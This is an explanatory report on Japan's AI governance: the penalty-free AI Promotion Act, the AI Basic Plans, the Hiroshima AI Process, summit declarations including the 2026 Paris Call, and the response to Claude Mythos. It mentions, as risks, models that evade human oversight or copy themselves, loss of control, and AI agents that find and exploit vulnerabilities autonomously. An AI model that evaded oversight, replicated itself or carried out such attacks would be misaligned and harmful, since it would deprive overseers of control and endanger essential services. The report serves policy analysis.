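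The Communists' recorded objection was to military AI. Their lawmaker Tetsuya Shiokawa argued for a ban on military uses, and his colleague Satoshi Inoue made the same argument in the upper house, according to Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Inoue calls for ban on military use of AI* (2025). The outlet is close to the party and reported its arguments more fully than anyone else's. The Communists were worried about what the Japanese state might do with AI, not about the lack of penalties for developers.

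The governing coalition had lost its lower house majority in October 2024 and needed other parties' votes, so the two larger opposition parties could have made penalties a condition of their support. They accepted the resolutions instead, which suggests that a law without penalties was close to the political consensus.

### The first AI Basic Plan

Prime Minister Takaichi's cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. The plan's first chapter sets the goal of making Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world", nearly the same phrase the LDP's project team used in 2024. According to the provisional translation, the Government of Japan's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), Japan trails even some smaller economies in AI investment and development, and the gap is growing each year. In response, the cabinet sought to get people and organisations using AI first, and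 to build up Japanese development from there. It wanted every generation to adopt a "try it out first" attitude.

Under the plan, the Digital Agency is to spread generative AI through the government, and other ministries are to promote AI in medicine, long-term care, farming, transport, policing and defence. The privacy regulator is to prepare changes to the consent rules so that developers can use certain kinds of data more easily. The cabinet also wanted more computing power, chips and domestic models, partly to protect Japan's sovereignty and partly to reduce its digital trade deficit.

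The plan came with funding. At the AI Strategic Headquarters meeting on 19 December, Takaichi said the government would invest 1 trillion yen (very roughly 6 billion dollars) in developing and introducing AI, according to The Japan News' *Japan Mulls ¥1 Tril. Investment in AI* (2025). "Now is the time to turn the tables," she said. The sum is several times Japan's private AI investment in 2024 but small compared with that of the United States.

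The opening chapter has a short passage on risk. The cabinet divided the dangers into technical risks such as invented facts, social risks such as discrimination, crime and excessive dependence, and national security risks "including cyberattacks". The passage does not mention loss of control or weapons of mass destruction. The cabinet wrote that the government must deal with risks promptly to "dispel public anxiety" and encourage people to try AI. It treated safety mainly as a way to win the trust needed for wider use.

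That approach can still produce useful safety work. The government promised to double Japan AISI's staff of 30. Under the plan's November outline, officials would also use Article 16 studies to track changing risks and the Article 13 guidelines to respond to them. Better evaluation would help against catastrophic risk whatever the motive for funding it. But an institute that mainly aims to reassure users may test for different things than one looking for dangerous capabilities.

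Officials intended to revise the plan every year for the time being. On 19 December Takaichi had already asked for investment targets and institutional reforms by the following summer, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026). The revised plan followed in July 2026.

### Explanations for the missing penalties

Several explanations are plausible, and more than one may be true. The most familiar is probably Japan's habit of administrative guidance, which helps explain why officials wanted to begin with requests, but not why they kept no stronger measure in reserve. *日本初の「AI 法」が成立* (2026), by lawyers at White & Case, describes the Act as no great departure from the government's earlier soft-law policy, and Article 16 is written in the language of guidance and advice. But Japan also uses penalties. The panel's table of AI risks lists criminal laws on fraud, computer viruses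 and unauthorised access. During the pandemic, the Diet added fines after less than a year of relying on requests to restaurants and bars. Japanese lawyers also put penalties in the February 2024 draft.

Ministers often mentioned the labour shortage. In December 2024 Ishiba spoke of robots and self-driving vehicles for factories and for regions that cannot find enough workers. The Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026) reports that the working-age population outside Tokyo has fallen by about 15 million, or roughly a fifth, in thirty years. It also cites an estimate that AI, robots and self-driving vehicles could save 17.2 per cent of working time, equal to the work of about 12 million people.

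The labour shortage explains Japan's enthusiasm for AI better than it explains the law's lack of penalties. The figures are a strong argument for using AI in care homes and on delivery routes, but a weak one for letting a frontier developer keep its test results from the government. Germany and Italy also have ageing populations, and both come under the EU AI Act, which has heavy fines.

Japan also had no domestic company at the frontier. In a talk that partly gave his personal views, Shoji Watanabe (2025), *AIの現状と課題*, said Japan was struggling to compete on scale in general-purpose models, though it might do well with smaller or specialised ones. The lack of a domestic frontier developer may have made the risk seem remote and rules hard to enforce, since the government had little direct experience of the risks and few of the developers' staff were within reach of its inspectors. But it could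 equally have been a reason for a tougher law. Japan had less to lose from penalties that applied only to the largest models, because they would have fallen almost entirely on foreign companies.

Japan's dependence on American companies could have discouraged it from using that freedom. The panel heard from Google, Microsoft and Meta at one meeting in September 2024, and a panel member had already warned that developers would avoid Japan if its rules were stricter than America's. Japan also relies on the United States for its defence, so its government might well hesitate to fine American technology companies.

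The evidence for this is circumstantial. It is normal for companies to give their views to a panel, and this one also heard from Japanese firms, academics and the city of Kobe. President Trump's decision to revoke his predecessor's AI order on 20 January 2025 cannot have caused the original choice to omit penalties, because the Cabinet Office had described its bill as a promotion law two months earlier, but it may have made the government less likely to change its mind. No public document shows that Washington asked Japan to leave out penalties, although such a request would probably have been private. The AI Basic Plan also shows that the cabinet was somewhat uncomfortable depending on foreign AI and wanted Japan to have its own capabilities.

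Fear of falling behind is the best-supported explanation. The panel, the Cabinet Office and the cabinet all gave it as a reason for action. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer who sat on the panel, lists it first among the government's reasons for the bill in *AI新法を読み解く* (2025), followed by public anxiety. It also explains details that the other explanations do not, such as the duty on businesses to try to use AI actively.

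One weakness of this argument against penalties is that Japan fell behind while it had no AI law. Watanabe blamed slow development on factors such as too little investment, a shortage of skilled people, the language and Japanese caution. He thought use was low partly because people did not see the benefits and feared malfunctions. If fear keeps people from using AI, firmer rules might increase use. In a survey the panel cited, 22 per cent of people who were reluctant or undecided about using generative AI said they would want to use it if there were a proper way to monitor and audit it.

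The fear also has little to do with frontier developers. The February 2024 draft had shown how a law could put penalties on a handful of them and leave small companies and ordinary users alone. Two of the people who wrote it sat on the panel, so the members knew of this option, but they did not explain in the interim report why they did not adopt it. They did raise one practical difficulty with choosing which models to regulate. Other countries use training compute or number of users, but developers were now building highly capable models that did not depend on scale. That is a good reason to look for a better test, and the members recommended further study of the question.

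## What part has Japan played in international talks on AI risk?

Japan's main contribution is the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. The code covers dangers including biological weapons and models that copy themselves. Japan also signed the main statements at the AI summits of 2023, 2024 and 2025. In November 2026 Prime Minister Takaichi told other leaders at a meeting that loss of control over AI was a security challenge, but her government did not join the declaration that followed.

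### The Hiroshima AI Process

Takaichi dates Japan's role from 2016, when she was minister of internal affairs. In her message to a Tokyo meeting in March 2026, she recalled that Japan had proposed international discussion of principles for AI development at a G7 ministers' meeting in 2016.

The G7 leaders took up generative AI at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, about a week after the AI Strategy Council first met, and launched the process named after the city. On 30 October they published eleven guiding principles for developers of advanced AI and a code of conduct with the same eleven headings and more practical detail. In December the G7 combined both documents in a wider policy framework, according to a paper by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. It also extended the principles to everyone who provides or uses advanced AI. The code asks developers to:

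1. look for risks, test for them and reduce them, before release and afterwards;
2. watch for weaknesses, incidents and misuse once a system is in use;
3. publish what a system can do, its limits and its proper uses;
4. share information about risks and incidents with companies, governments and researchers;
5. adopt and disclose policies for managing risk;
6. invest in security, including the protection of model weights;
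7. help people recognise AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks;
8. give priority to research that reduces safety and security risks;
9. give priority to AI that helps with problems such as climate change and disease;
10. support international technical standards;
11. protect personal data and intellectual property.

The code's first point matters most for catastrophic risk. In it, the G7 asked developers to consider whether their systems could help people obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks or interfere with critical infrastructure. It also asked them to consider models that copy themselves or train other models, which is the closest the code comes to addressing loss of control. Points 2, 4 and 6 would also help, because governments need to hear about incidents early and developers can't control a model once it is stolen.

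Much of this list closely follows the promises that AI companies had made to the White House that summer. Japan contributed less by writing it than by getting the whole G7 to adopt it. Even so, Japanese officials had helped negotiate a text on weapons and self-copying models well before 2025, when Kiuchi and the Cabinet Office presented lists of AI risks that left these dangers out. Ignorance cannot explain the omission, but officials may have seen such dangers as a matter for diplomats and the American companies.

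The code has large gaps. The G7 did not define precisely which systems count as advanced, and it set no level of danger at which a company should stop development. Developers should attend to the listed risks "as appropriate", and each government may apply the code in its own way.

### Reports to the OECD

Without reports, outsiders have little way of knowing who follows the code. In March 2024, G7 ministers agreed to develop a system for monitoring compliance. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) opened the system in February 2025 after a trial.

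Developers answer a questionnaire on subjects including how they identify risks, secure their systems, handle incidents and inform the public, and the OECD publishes the answers. Thirteen companies had promised to take part by the launch. Six were American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and seven were Japanese: Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank. Meta and xAI, which both build frontier models, were not among them. Twenty organisations filed in the first round that spring.

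A company that does not file faces no penalty beyond possible embarrassment. The OECD does not audit the answers, so a company can describe its testing at length without revealing the results. The reports are still useful for comparing companies' procedures, and they give officials a starting point for questions. They could matter more if Japan accepted them as reports under a revised AI Promotion Act, as companies in Japan would like.

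Japan has worked hard to widen support for the Hiroshima AI Process. In May 2024 it started the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group for governments that support the spirit of the process. The group had 59 member countries and regions by November 2025 and about 70 by the time of Japan's statement to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2026. Members exchange information but do not have to make their companies report, so membership shows that the principles are popular, which is much easier to achieve than compliance.

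### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Japan, 27 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether through deliberate misuse or problems of control. They did not have to agree on how likely such harm was. Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, acknowledged at the summit that there was no consensus on how, when or even whether the risks would materialise, The Logic reported.

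In Seoul in May 2024, Japan joined both the leaders' declaration and a longer statement by ministers. The ministers planned to work on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their examples included a model that helps someone make chemical or biological weapons and one that evades human oversight. The Japanese government had endorsed international texts on both main kinds of catastrophic risk before its panel on AI legislation first met that August. The panel later found no Japanese law that applied to uncontrollable AI and did not propose one.

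Sixteen AI companies, none of them Japanese, also made promises in Seoul. They said they would publish plans for managing severe risks, and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep those risks below a limit they had set.

The Paris summit of February 2025 focused more on economic opportunity. Japan signed the final statement, along with some 60 other countries and regional blocs, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government complained that the statement was not clear enough on global governance and said too little about national security, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, by CSIS, an American think tank. The Americans reportedly thought the text too multilateral and disliked its references to inclusivity and diversity.

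The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), as published by Canada's Prime Minister's Office, includes access to AI, jobs and the environment among its priorities. Safety appears in a list of desirable qualities, and the Hiroshima AI Process in a list of existing initiatives. In *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, Olson contrasted the statement's "hazy goals" with the specific promises on testing that companies had made at the two earlier summits. Japan's signature shows that it will sometimes sign a text that the United States does not, at least when the text requires very little.

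During the summit Japan also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the United States, Britain and the European Union had signed in September 2024. The treaty binds only the states that ratify it. Parties must assess the effects of AI on human rights and consider whether some uses need a ban or moratorium. But the convention excludes national defence and lets each state decide how to deal with private companies. It covers how AI systems in general affect people, and it places no special duties on frontier developers.

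At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, Takaichi said in a video message that countries should minimise the risks of AI, and gave information security as the leading example. She also welcomed an Indian AI company as a new partner in the Hiroshima AI Process and invited ministers from the Friends Group to Tokyo in March.

### The Paris meeting of November 2026

By the autumn of 2026, AI agents had broken into real companies, and some governments wanted firmer international arrangements. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that on 22 September, during the United Nations General Assembly, Canada and 19 other countries asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and support verification. The same day, Trump told the assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

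While France held the G7 presidency, its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, proposed that the G7 countries test advanced models together and share information on risks and incidents. She said the United States would not join a statement with the other six and wanted to wait for its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), citing Politico Europe. A White House official called the plan vague and feared unnecessary bureaucracy.

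President Emmanuel Macron then held his own meeting on Monday 9 November, in Paris and by video, with about fifty participants. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), they included the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain, and the American treasury secretary. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Yoshua Bengio also attended.

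Takaichi joined online. In her statement, which ASCII.jp (2026) published in full, she said frontier AI was creating new opportunities but also new security challenges, namely misuse, such as cyberattacks, and "制御の喪失" (loss of control). She said countries had to cooperate because the effects crossed borders.

Her statement was a clear change from her own cabinet's AI Basic Plan of eleven months earlier, which did not mention loss of control in its account of AI risks. She treated loss of control as a security problem, alongside attacks Japan was already dealing with, and no longer as a worry of some academics. She did not say what Japan would do if it happened. She offered to deepen cooperation on risk assessment and information sharing, draw on Japan AISI's expertise, and promote effective use of the Hiroshima AI Process. She added that Japan was reviewing its AI law.

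She also said that countries shared the goal of making frontier AI safe but could take different approaches, including to supervision.

### What the Paris Call contains, and who signed it

The meeting ended with the "Paris Call for AI safety and security". Its signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, using the existing international network of AI safety institutes. Evaluators would focus especially on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and loss of control. The signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, in one public collection. They also promised better early warnings of serious incidents, including possible losses of control.

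Developers promised to disclose the known risks of their systems, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, strengthen internal oversight and have ways to shut the systems down. Governments promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. They also planned confidential channels for whistleblowers to report dangers without fear of retaliation.

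The Paris Call deals with catastrophic risk much more directly than the Paris statement of 2025. It also improves on the Hiroshima code, because developers commit to shutdown mechanisms and governments take on tasks of their own. But like the code, it is voluntary. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties.

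The six countries that signed the international declaration on AI safety and security were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Tokyo's Sakana AI, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026), which cites the Canadian prime minister's office. Sakana AI thus accepted commitments in a text that the Japanese government declined to join. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

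Some accounts suggest wider agreement. NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) translates a post in which Macron wrote that he had obtained commitments "from everyone". Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* names Japan among the first governments to endorse the text. That is almost certainly a mistake, because Japan is not on the Canadian list and its government confirmed the next day that it had not joined. Takaichi's attendance may have caused the error.

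### Why Japan stayed out

Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara, the government's main spokesman, gave the reason at a press conference on 10 November. He said Japan was considering its response in light of international discussions and should not prejudge any particular approach at this stage. The Egyptian outlet Sada El-Balad reports the same reason and describes Japan's position as a decision not to sign. Neither Kihara's reported remarks nor Takaichi's statement identifies anything in the text that Japan opposed.

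Lack of time may have played a part. According to Jiji Press, Kihara said France had announced the meeting only late the previous week, and a Japanese government would normally consult several ministries before accepting such commitments. He said Takaichi had attended because it was important to explain Japan's views and work. She also had a domestic reason to attend, since she faced criticism for missing a G7 leaders' video call on the evening of 2 October.

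But short notice is a better explanation for signing late than for refusing to sign, since the text is still open for signature. France and Japan also had regular contact on the subject. Macron and Takaichi set up a high-level dialogue in a joint statement on AI in April 2026, and officials first met in Paris on 19 June, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *1st Japan-France High-Level Dialogue on AI* (2026).

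The revision of the AI Promotion Act probably better explains why Japan did not sign. The review working group had held its first discussion only twelve days before the Paris meeting. If Japan had signed, it would have accepted positions on liability, whistleblowers and outside evaluation before its own advisers had reported. This explanation closely fits Kihara's wording. It does not fully excuse the decision, because the text is not legally binding and Canada signed while some of its own AI rules were still proposals.

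Libnanews instead emphasised Takaichi's support for technical cooperation and her view that states could supervise models in different ways. On that reading, Japan was willing to share test methods but did not want a common system of oversight. This would continue Japanese policy, since the Hiroshima code already lets governments apply it in their own ways. Japan may also have preferred to build on a process it had led, and Takaichi told the meeting she would urge other countries to use it.

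The absence of the United States might also have mattered. Le Hénanff said it was the only G7 member that held up her proposal in October, which suggests that Japan could have accepted a similar text if the United States had joined. Japan is evidently willing to sign security texts on AI when the United States leads. In mid-November, less than a week after the Paris meeting, the State Department released a declaration on protecting AI supply chains that Japan, the United States, Britain and seven other countries had signed. According to Jiji Press, it was drafted with China in mind.

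Still, that declaration is weak evidence, because it was about keeping technology from rivals and not about the behaviour of frontier models. Britain also attended the Paris meeting and is not among the signatories. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to take AI to the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. Japan's caution was not unusual among the larger powers, though Canada, the Netherlands and Norway signed despite also depending on American protection.

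### Do voluntary texts help?

Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents of the Paris Call but that "it will never work" without regulators to follow up. He was criticising Canada, but the objection applies at least as strongly to Japan, which has spent more than three years promoting a code that no one enforces. A company under commercial pressure can drop a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive, and the rest of the world may not find out until something goes wrong.

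Supporters of Japan's approach can reply that a stricter text would lose the support of the United States, where most frontier developers are based. A treaty among countries that build few frontier models would do little to constrain those developers. The United States did agree to the Hiroshima code, and American companies have filed reports under it.

This reply was strong in 2023 but is weaker now, because the United States has also turned down voluntary texts. It refused the mild Paris statement of 2025, a G7 working group in October 2026 and the Paris Call that November. Making a text voluntary is evidently not enough to get the United States to join, and each further concession leaves less for the other countries to agree on.

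American companies, however, sometimes sign when their government does not, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did in Paris. That gives Japan more options than assumed in the reply, although a company's signature can't replace government inspection. Google and Meta did not sign, which also shows the limits of relying on voluntary commitments.

Voluntary texts are more useful than critics tend to allow, because they settle vocabulary and procedures that a legislature can later make compulsory. A company that has already reported to the OECD will also find it harder to call a similar legal duty impossible. Japan could write these procedures into its own law without waiting for a treaty. It could also ask the G7 to update the Hiroshima code, which predates attacks by swarms of AI agents, by adding outside checks on companies' reports and adopting the Paris Call's shutdown mechanisms. Takaichi's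 promise to promote the code's "effective use" does not commit Japan to either step.

### The planned AI summit in Japan

A summit in Japan would be an obvious place to propose such changes. On 19 December 2025, Takaichi told officials to arrange one as early as possible so that governments and researchers could discuss AI risks, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan*. The Japan News' *Japan Aims to Host AI Summit in 2028* (2025) gives 2028 as the target and reports that the government also hoped to raise Japan's standing and attract AI companies, skilled workers and investment. Those aims could easily make safety a lower priority at the summit, much as they did in Paris in 2025.

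The next summit in the series that began at Bletchley will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Switzerland expected to host 2027 AI Summit, announcement likely on Thursday* (2026) mentions an agreement that Israel would organise the 2028 summit, but the process for choosing hosts is informal. The first country to claim a year then negotiates with the others, which an Indian official compared to reserving a bus seat with a handkerchief.

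Macron endorsed Japan's plan in the April 2026 joint statement. In November Takaichi again promised to hold the summit early, but did not name a year. If Israel keeps its 2028 slot, Japan would have to negotiate a swap, wait until 2029 or hold a meeting outside the series.

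## What did the government do when Claude Mythos appeared in 2026?

The government treated Claude Mythos as an urgent threat to banks and other essential services. Within seven weeks of the model's release, ministers had brought together banks, technology companies and officials, and the financial regulator had asked banks to prepare for the discovery of many new software flaws. In July the cabinet revised the AI Basic Plan, giving cyberattacks far more attention. The government did much less about biological weapons or the risk of losing control of AI.

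### What Mythos could do

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but only to a small number of companies and organisations. With little human help, the model could search large amounts of source code for vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker into a system) and write working code to exploit them. Yamazaki reported for Reuters that Anthropic claimed the model had uncovered "thousands" of major vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser.

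If defenders get a model like Mythos before attackers do, they can use it just as effectively. Software companies need time to write patches, and their customers need time to install them. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone at once, criminals could have exploited flaws that nobody had yet fixed.

The figures came from Anthropic, which had an interest in making its model sound impressive. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested Mythos and drew more cautious conclusions. Japan's financial regulator, citing the institute's report, told banks in May that nobody had yet established whether frontier AI could break into well-defended systems. Ordinary precautions might therefore still work, although many organisations neglect them.

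### The banks come first

Satsuki Katayama, the minister for both finance and financial services, held the first meeting on 24 April with the governor of the Bank of Japan, the heads of the three megabanks (MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho), the head of the Tokyo Stock Exchange and a representative of the National Cybersecurity Office. She told them this was "a threat that is already upon us", according to the Financial Services Agency's transcript, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026).

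She began with finance because banks are closely connected and process payments in real time, so an attack on one could quickly disturb markets and destroy confidence in the others. Nearly everyone in Japan has an account, and those accounts are linked to public systems. She assumed a successful attack would cause prolonged disruption, but acknowledged that nobody yet knew where or how one would happen. The bank heads told her they had so far kept ahead of daily attacks, but that one bank could find out only so much about this threat alone.

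Katayama proposed a working group that she called a Japanese version of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for letting selected organisations use Mythos to find and fix flaws. The comparison overstated the similarity, because the megabanks, unlike Glasswing's members, did not have access to the model.

A reporter asked whether the group would discuss restricting such AI. Katayama said this was undecided and doubted that restriction was possible. Anthropic was limiting access for now, she said, but a future model might be open to everyone, like the free operating system Linux. She added that the same models might be useful for defence.

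Her point about open models is a strong argument for repairing systems quickly, because Japan cannot count on every developer to be as careful as Anthropic. It is a weaker argument against rules for developers, because even a delay of a few months gives banks time to install patches, which was the purpose of limiting access to Mythos.

### Takaichi's "race against time"

Prime Minister Takaichi became publicly involved on 12 May, when she told ministers at an informal cabinet meeting to take cybersecurity measures as soon as possible. She asked Hisashi Matsumoto, the minister for digital transformation and cybersecurity, to compile the measures. Ministries would also meet to discuss critical infrastructure (services such as power and telecommunications) and ways to find and repair vulnerabilities, according to Jiji Press' *Japan's Takaichi Urges Govt to Take Cybersecurity Measures*. Matsumoto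 told reporters that Japan had to prevent people from using Mythos to break into its systems.

On the same day, Katayama met the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in Tokyo. She said the financial working group would receive information from the US government, as Okasaka reported for Reuters.

The group, chaired by a Mizuho executive, has 36 member organisations and first met on 14 May. The membership list in the Financial Services Agency's *Working Group under the "Public-Private Coordination Meeting on Strengthening Cybersecurity Measures"* (2026) includes Anthropic's Japanese unit, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Fujitsu, NEC and Japan AISI. The agency keeps the discussions secret for security reasons, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from judging how much the developers disclosed. The developers' presence at least gave officials a chance to question them directly, which the AI Promotion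 Act could not have forced them to accept.

Also on 14 May, Masaaki Taira brought Takaichi a proposal from the LDP. Taira had led the party's first AI project team in 2023 and now headed its cybersecurity headquarters. He warned of attacks using Mythos and called for stronger defences at every critical infrastructure operator, not only banks. "Finding vulnerabilities (in systems) is a race against time," Takaichi told him, according to Jiji Press' *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"*.

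The three megabanks were still trying to get access to Mythos that day. Until they had it, they could not use it to search their own software for flaws before attackers did, and had to wait for others to find the flaws and supply patches.

On 18 May the National Cybersecurity Office announced Project YATA-Shield, a government-wide package. Officials were to warn infrastructure operators, support training and search important government systems for vulnerabilities. They would also test measures in finance before extending them to other sectors.

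### What the regulator asked of banks

The most detailed instructions came on 22 May, when the Financial Services Agency and the Bank of Japan sent financial institutions a list of short-term measures. The agency's *Request Regarding "Short-Term Measures for Financial Institutions"* (2026) gives about a month as a guide for carrying them out. Officials insisted that chief executives take part and not leave the matter to their computer departments.

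Each institution was to identify its most important services, starting with those that people can reach from the internet, such as online banking. It was then to:

- close unneeded network ports, remove surplus administrator accounts and install overdue patches;
- move staff from other projects to patching;
- check that its contractors would install patches at night and on holidays, and could cope if many banks needed them at once;
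- add other barriers, such as filters that block known attacks, where it could not patch quickly.

Banks normally test a patch before installing it, because a faulty one can bring down a payment system. Officials suggested narrowing these tests where waiting was more dangerous, but warned that this could cause more breakdowns.

They also asked executives to consider suspending important services, such as online banking, if the danger of an attack rose, and to set the criteria in advance. The working group had discussed this idea two days earlier, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes Financial System Shutdown in Mythos Attack*.

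The whole document was a request, in the tradition of administrative guidance. It did not apply to the companies that build frontier models, and the agency has no comparable authority over them.

### The LDP's AI White Paper 2.0

The LDP's digital policy headquarters published its AI White Paper 2.0 on 19 May. Most of it is about growth, with chapters on robots, self-driving vehicles, chips, data centres and schools. But it also describes AI-based cyber defence as no longer optional and as a precondition for everything else the party wanted.

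The party asked officials to start checking infrastructure for vulnerabilities without waiting for a new cyber defence law to take effect. It wanted plans for keeping services running during AI-driven attacks, and exercises across the financial industry. It also wanted officials to study the safety reports that developers publish with their models and share the findings across the government. Studying the reports would take few resources, and Japan depends heavily on foreign developers for information about what their models can do.

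The white paper also proposes strengthening the AI Promotion Act. The party asked the Cabinet Office to consider measures, including penalties, against "malicious" businesses that do not comply with requests under Article 16. It argued that in an emergency Japan must not know less than the United States, Europe and China, whose governments have wider powers to demand information.

The February 2024 draft law had made much the same argument. Three of the five people who wrote it, Ikegai, Okada and Tonomura, were in the working group for the new white paper. The party acknowledged the draft as a foundation of the AI Promotion Act and asked the government to keep studying another idea from the draft, safety reports from companies whose AI is especially important to society.

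The party also rejected Japan's usual practice of starting work on a law only after serious damage has shown the need for one. It argued that AI was changing too quickly for that and that the Diet should update laws in advance. This is a better rule for catastrophic risk than the one the government's panel adopted in 2025, which favoured voluntary efforts wherever officials could expect them to work.

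The party went well beyond cyber defence in one sentence, asking Japan to lead international talks on auditing especially powerful models that could threaten society, and on how to contain one that had become a threat. It gave the task to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications as part of the Hiroshima AI Process, but did not say what containment would involve.

### The revised AI Basic Plan

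Mythos changed the contents of the July revision of the AI Basic Plan, but the revision was already under way when the model appeared. Takaichi had ordered the revision nearly four months earlier, and the Cabinet Office's April discussion paper shows that officials had been discussing a stronger Japan AISI since February. Some press accounts present the revision as a response to Mythos, which is only partly right. Asia Today, a Korean newspaper citing Japan's Mainichi, calls the model the direct trigger for the change of policy.

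The government released the draft on Friday 19 June and invited comments. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, replied on 23 June in *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026). It complained that the comment period was shorter than a week and asked for about a month. The government had no legal duty to consult, but the association pointed out that the government had handled the AI Promotion Act guidelines similarly.

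The complaint is fair because officials had allowed four weeks for comments on the panel's 2024 draft report, and the revised plan covers the whole economy. The threat from Mythos was a good reason to hurry the cyber measures, but not the policies on schools, farming and employment. The cyber measures the association quoted from the June draft are almost unchanged in the final plan.

Ministers approved the plan at the AI Strategic Headquarters on 10 July and the cabinet adopted it on 14 July. The official English translation is the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026). The cabinet kept the three headings it had used for risk in December, but gave different examples:

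| Kind of risk | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Invented facts | Large-scale failures caused by chains of malfunctions |
| Social | Discrimination, crime, excessive dependence | Unclear responsibility, effects on employment |
| National security | Cyberattacks | Autonomous cyberattacks |

The December examples mostly describe a chatbot that gives a bad answer or a person who misuses one. By July the cabinet was also worried about AI agents. It described an agent that finds vulnerabilities, works out how to exploit them, carries out the attack and revises its methods as it goes. It also wrote that the risks were becoming "increasingly complex and serious". UDN's *日本修訂AI基本計畫 著重危機管理與主權AI*, which draws on the Mainichi and the Asahi, noted the greater emphasis on crisis management.

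The cabinet assigned the main cyber measures to twelve ministries and agencies. Much of this work continued Project YATA-Shield, including its checks of government systems, which officials would now carry out with frontier AI. Officials were also to work more closely with foreign governments and AI developers, and to urge software vendors to find and fix flaws earlier. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) puts the cooperation with foreign governments and developers near the top. That is reasonable, because no Japanese agency could have warned the country about Mythos by itself.

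Japan AISI was to evaluate frontier models before they caused harm, to prevent threats to national security. It would recruit more technical experts and pass its results to the ministries so they could change their rules. The cabinet promised to keep the AI Promotion Act under review, without mentioning penalties.

### What stayed the same

The cabinet did not slow its promotion of AI. It kept its "AI-friendly" goal from December and added a new slogan, "AI Transformation", meaning that every organisation should redesign its work around AI. About 180,000 government employees were to use the state's own AI platform, which would soon include agents. According to UDN, the government and companies planned to invest 23.1 trillion yen in industry-specific AI and 10.5 trillion yen in AI for robots and vehicles by fiscal year 2040.

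The government also still worried about falling behind. The cabinet wrote that Japan's gap with growing countries in AI use and private investment had widened by 2025. UDN cites a Stanford University estimate that Japanese AI investment that year was $1.11 billion, less than 0.5% of the American figure.

The cabinet even took Mythos as another reason to use AI. If attackers could find flaws with frontier models, defenders needed the same models to find them first. This is probably true of cyber defence, but it does not justify faster adoption of agents in hospitals and town halls, because every new agent with access to an organisation's files gives attackers another target. The cabinet addressed this risk only in part, by promising rules for public bodies that introduce agents.

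In the plan's opening, the cabinet also wrote that AI coding has made "AI creating AI" possible, listing this among the technology's new abilities alongside better reasoning and image recognition. Two months later, Amodei cited the same advance as one of his two reasons for slowing frontier AI development.

### Dependence on foreign models

The megabanks' position in May had shown a risk of depending on foreign AI, because the best tool for checking their software belonged to an American company that decided who could use it. Japan could ask for access but could not require the company to grant it, and it had no comparable model of its own.

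In the plan, the cabinet responded with "AI sovereignty", which the LDP had promoted in its white paper. The LDP wanted Japan to control its own data, computers and models in defence, government and critical infrastructure, and to use the best foreign technology elsewhere. The cabinet took much the same position. It warned against "excessive dependence on any particular country or company" and wanted strategic systems to have "resilience against disruptions". The Japanese term in the June draft, 耐遮断性, is more pointed and means roughly the ability to withstand being cut off.

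Using several suppliers is a practical way to achieve some of this, because a ministry can switch to another if one company withdraws a model. But it does not help much when only one or two companies have a model with the necessary ability, as with Mythos. Japan's plans for specialised industrial AI would not fill that gap either, because a model trained to run a shipyard can't search a bank's software for unknown flaws.

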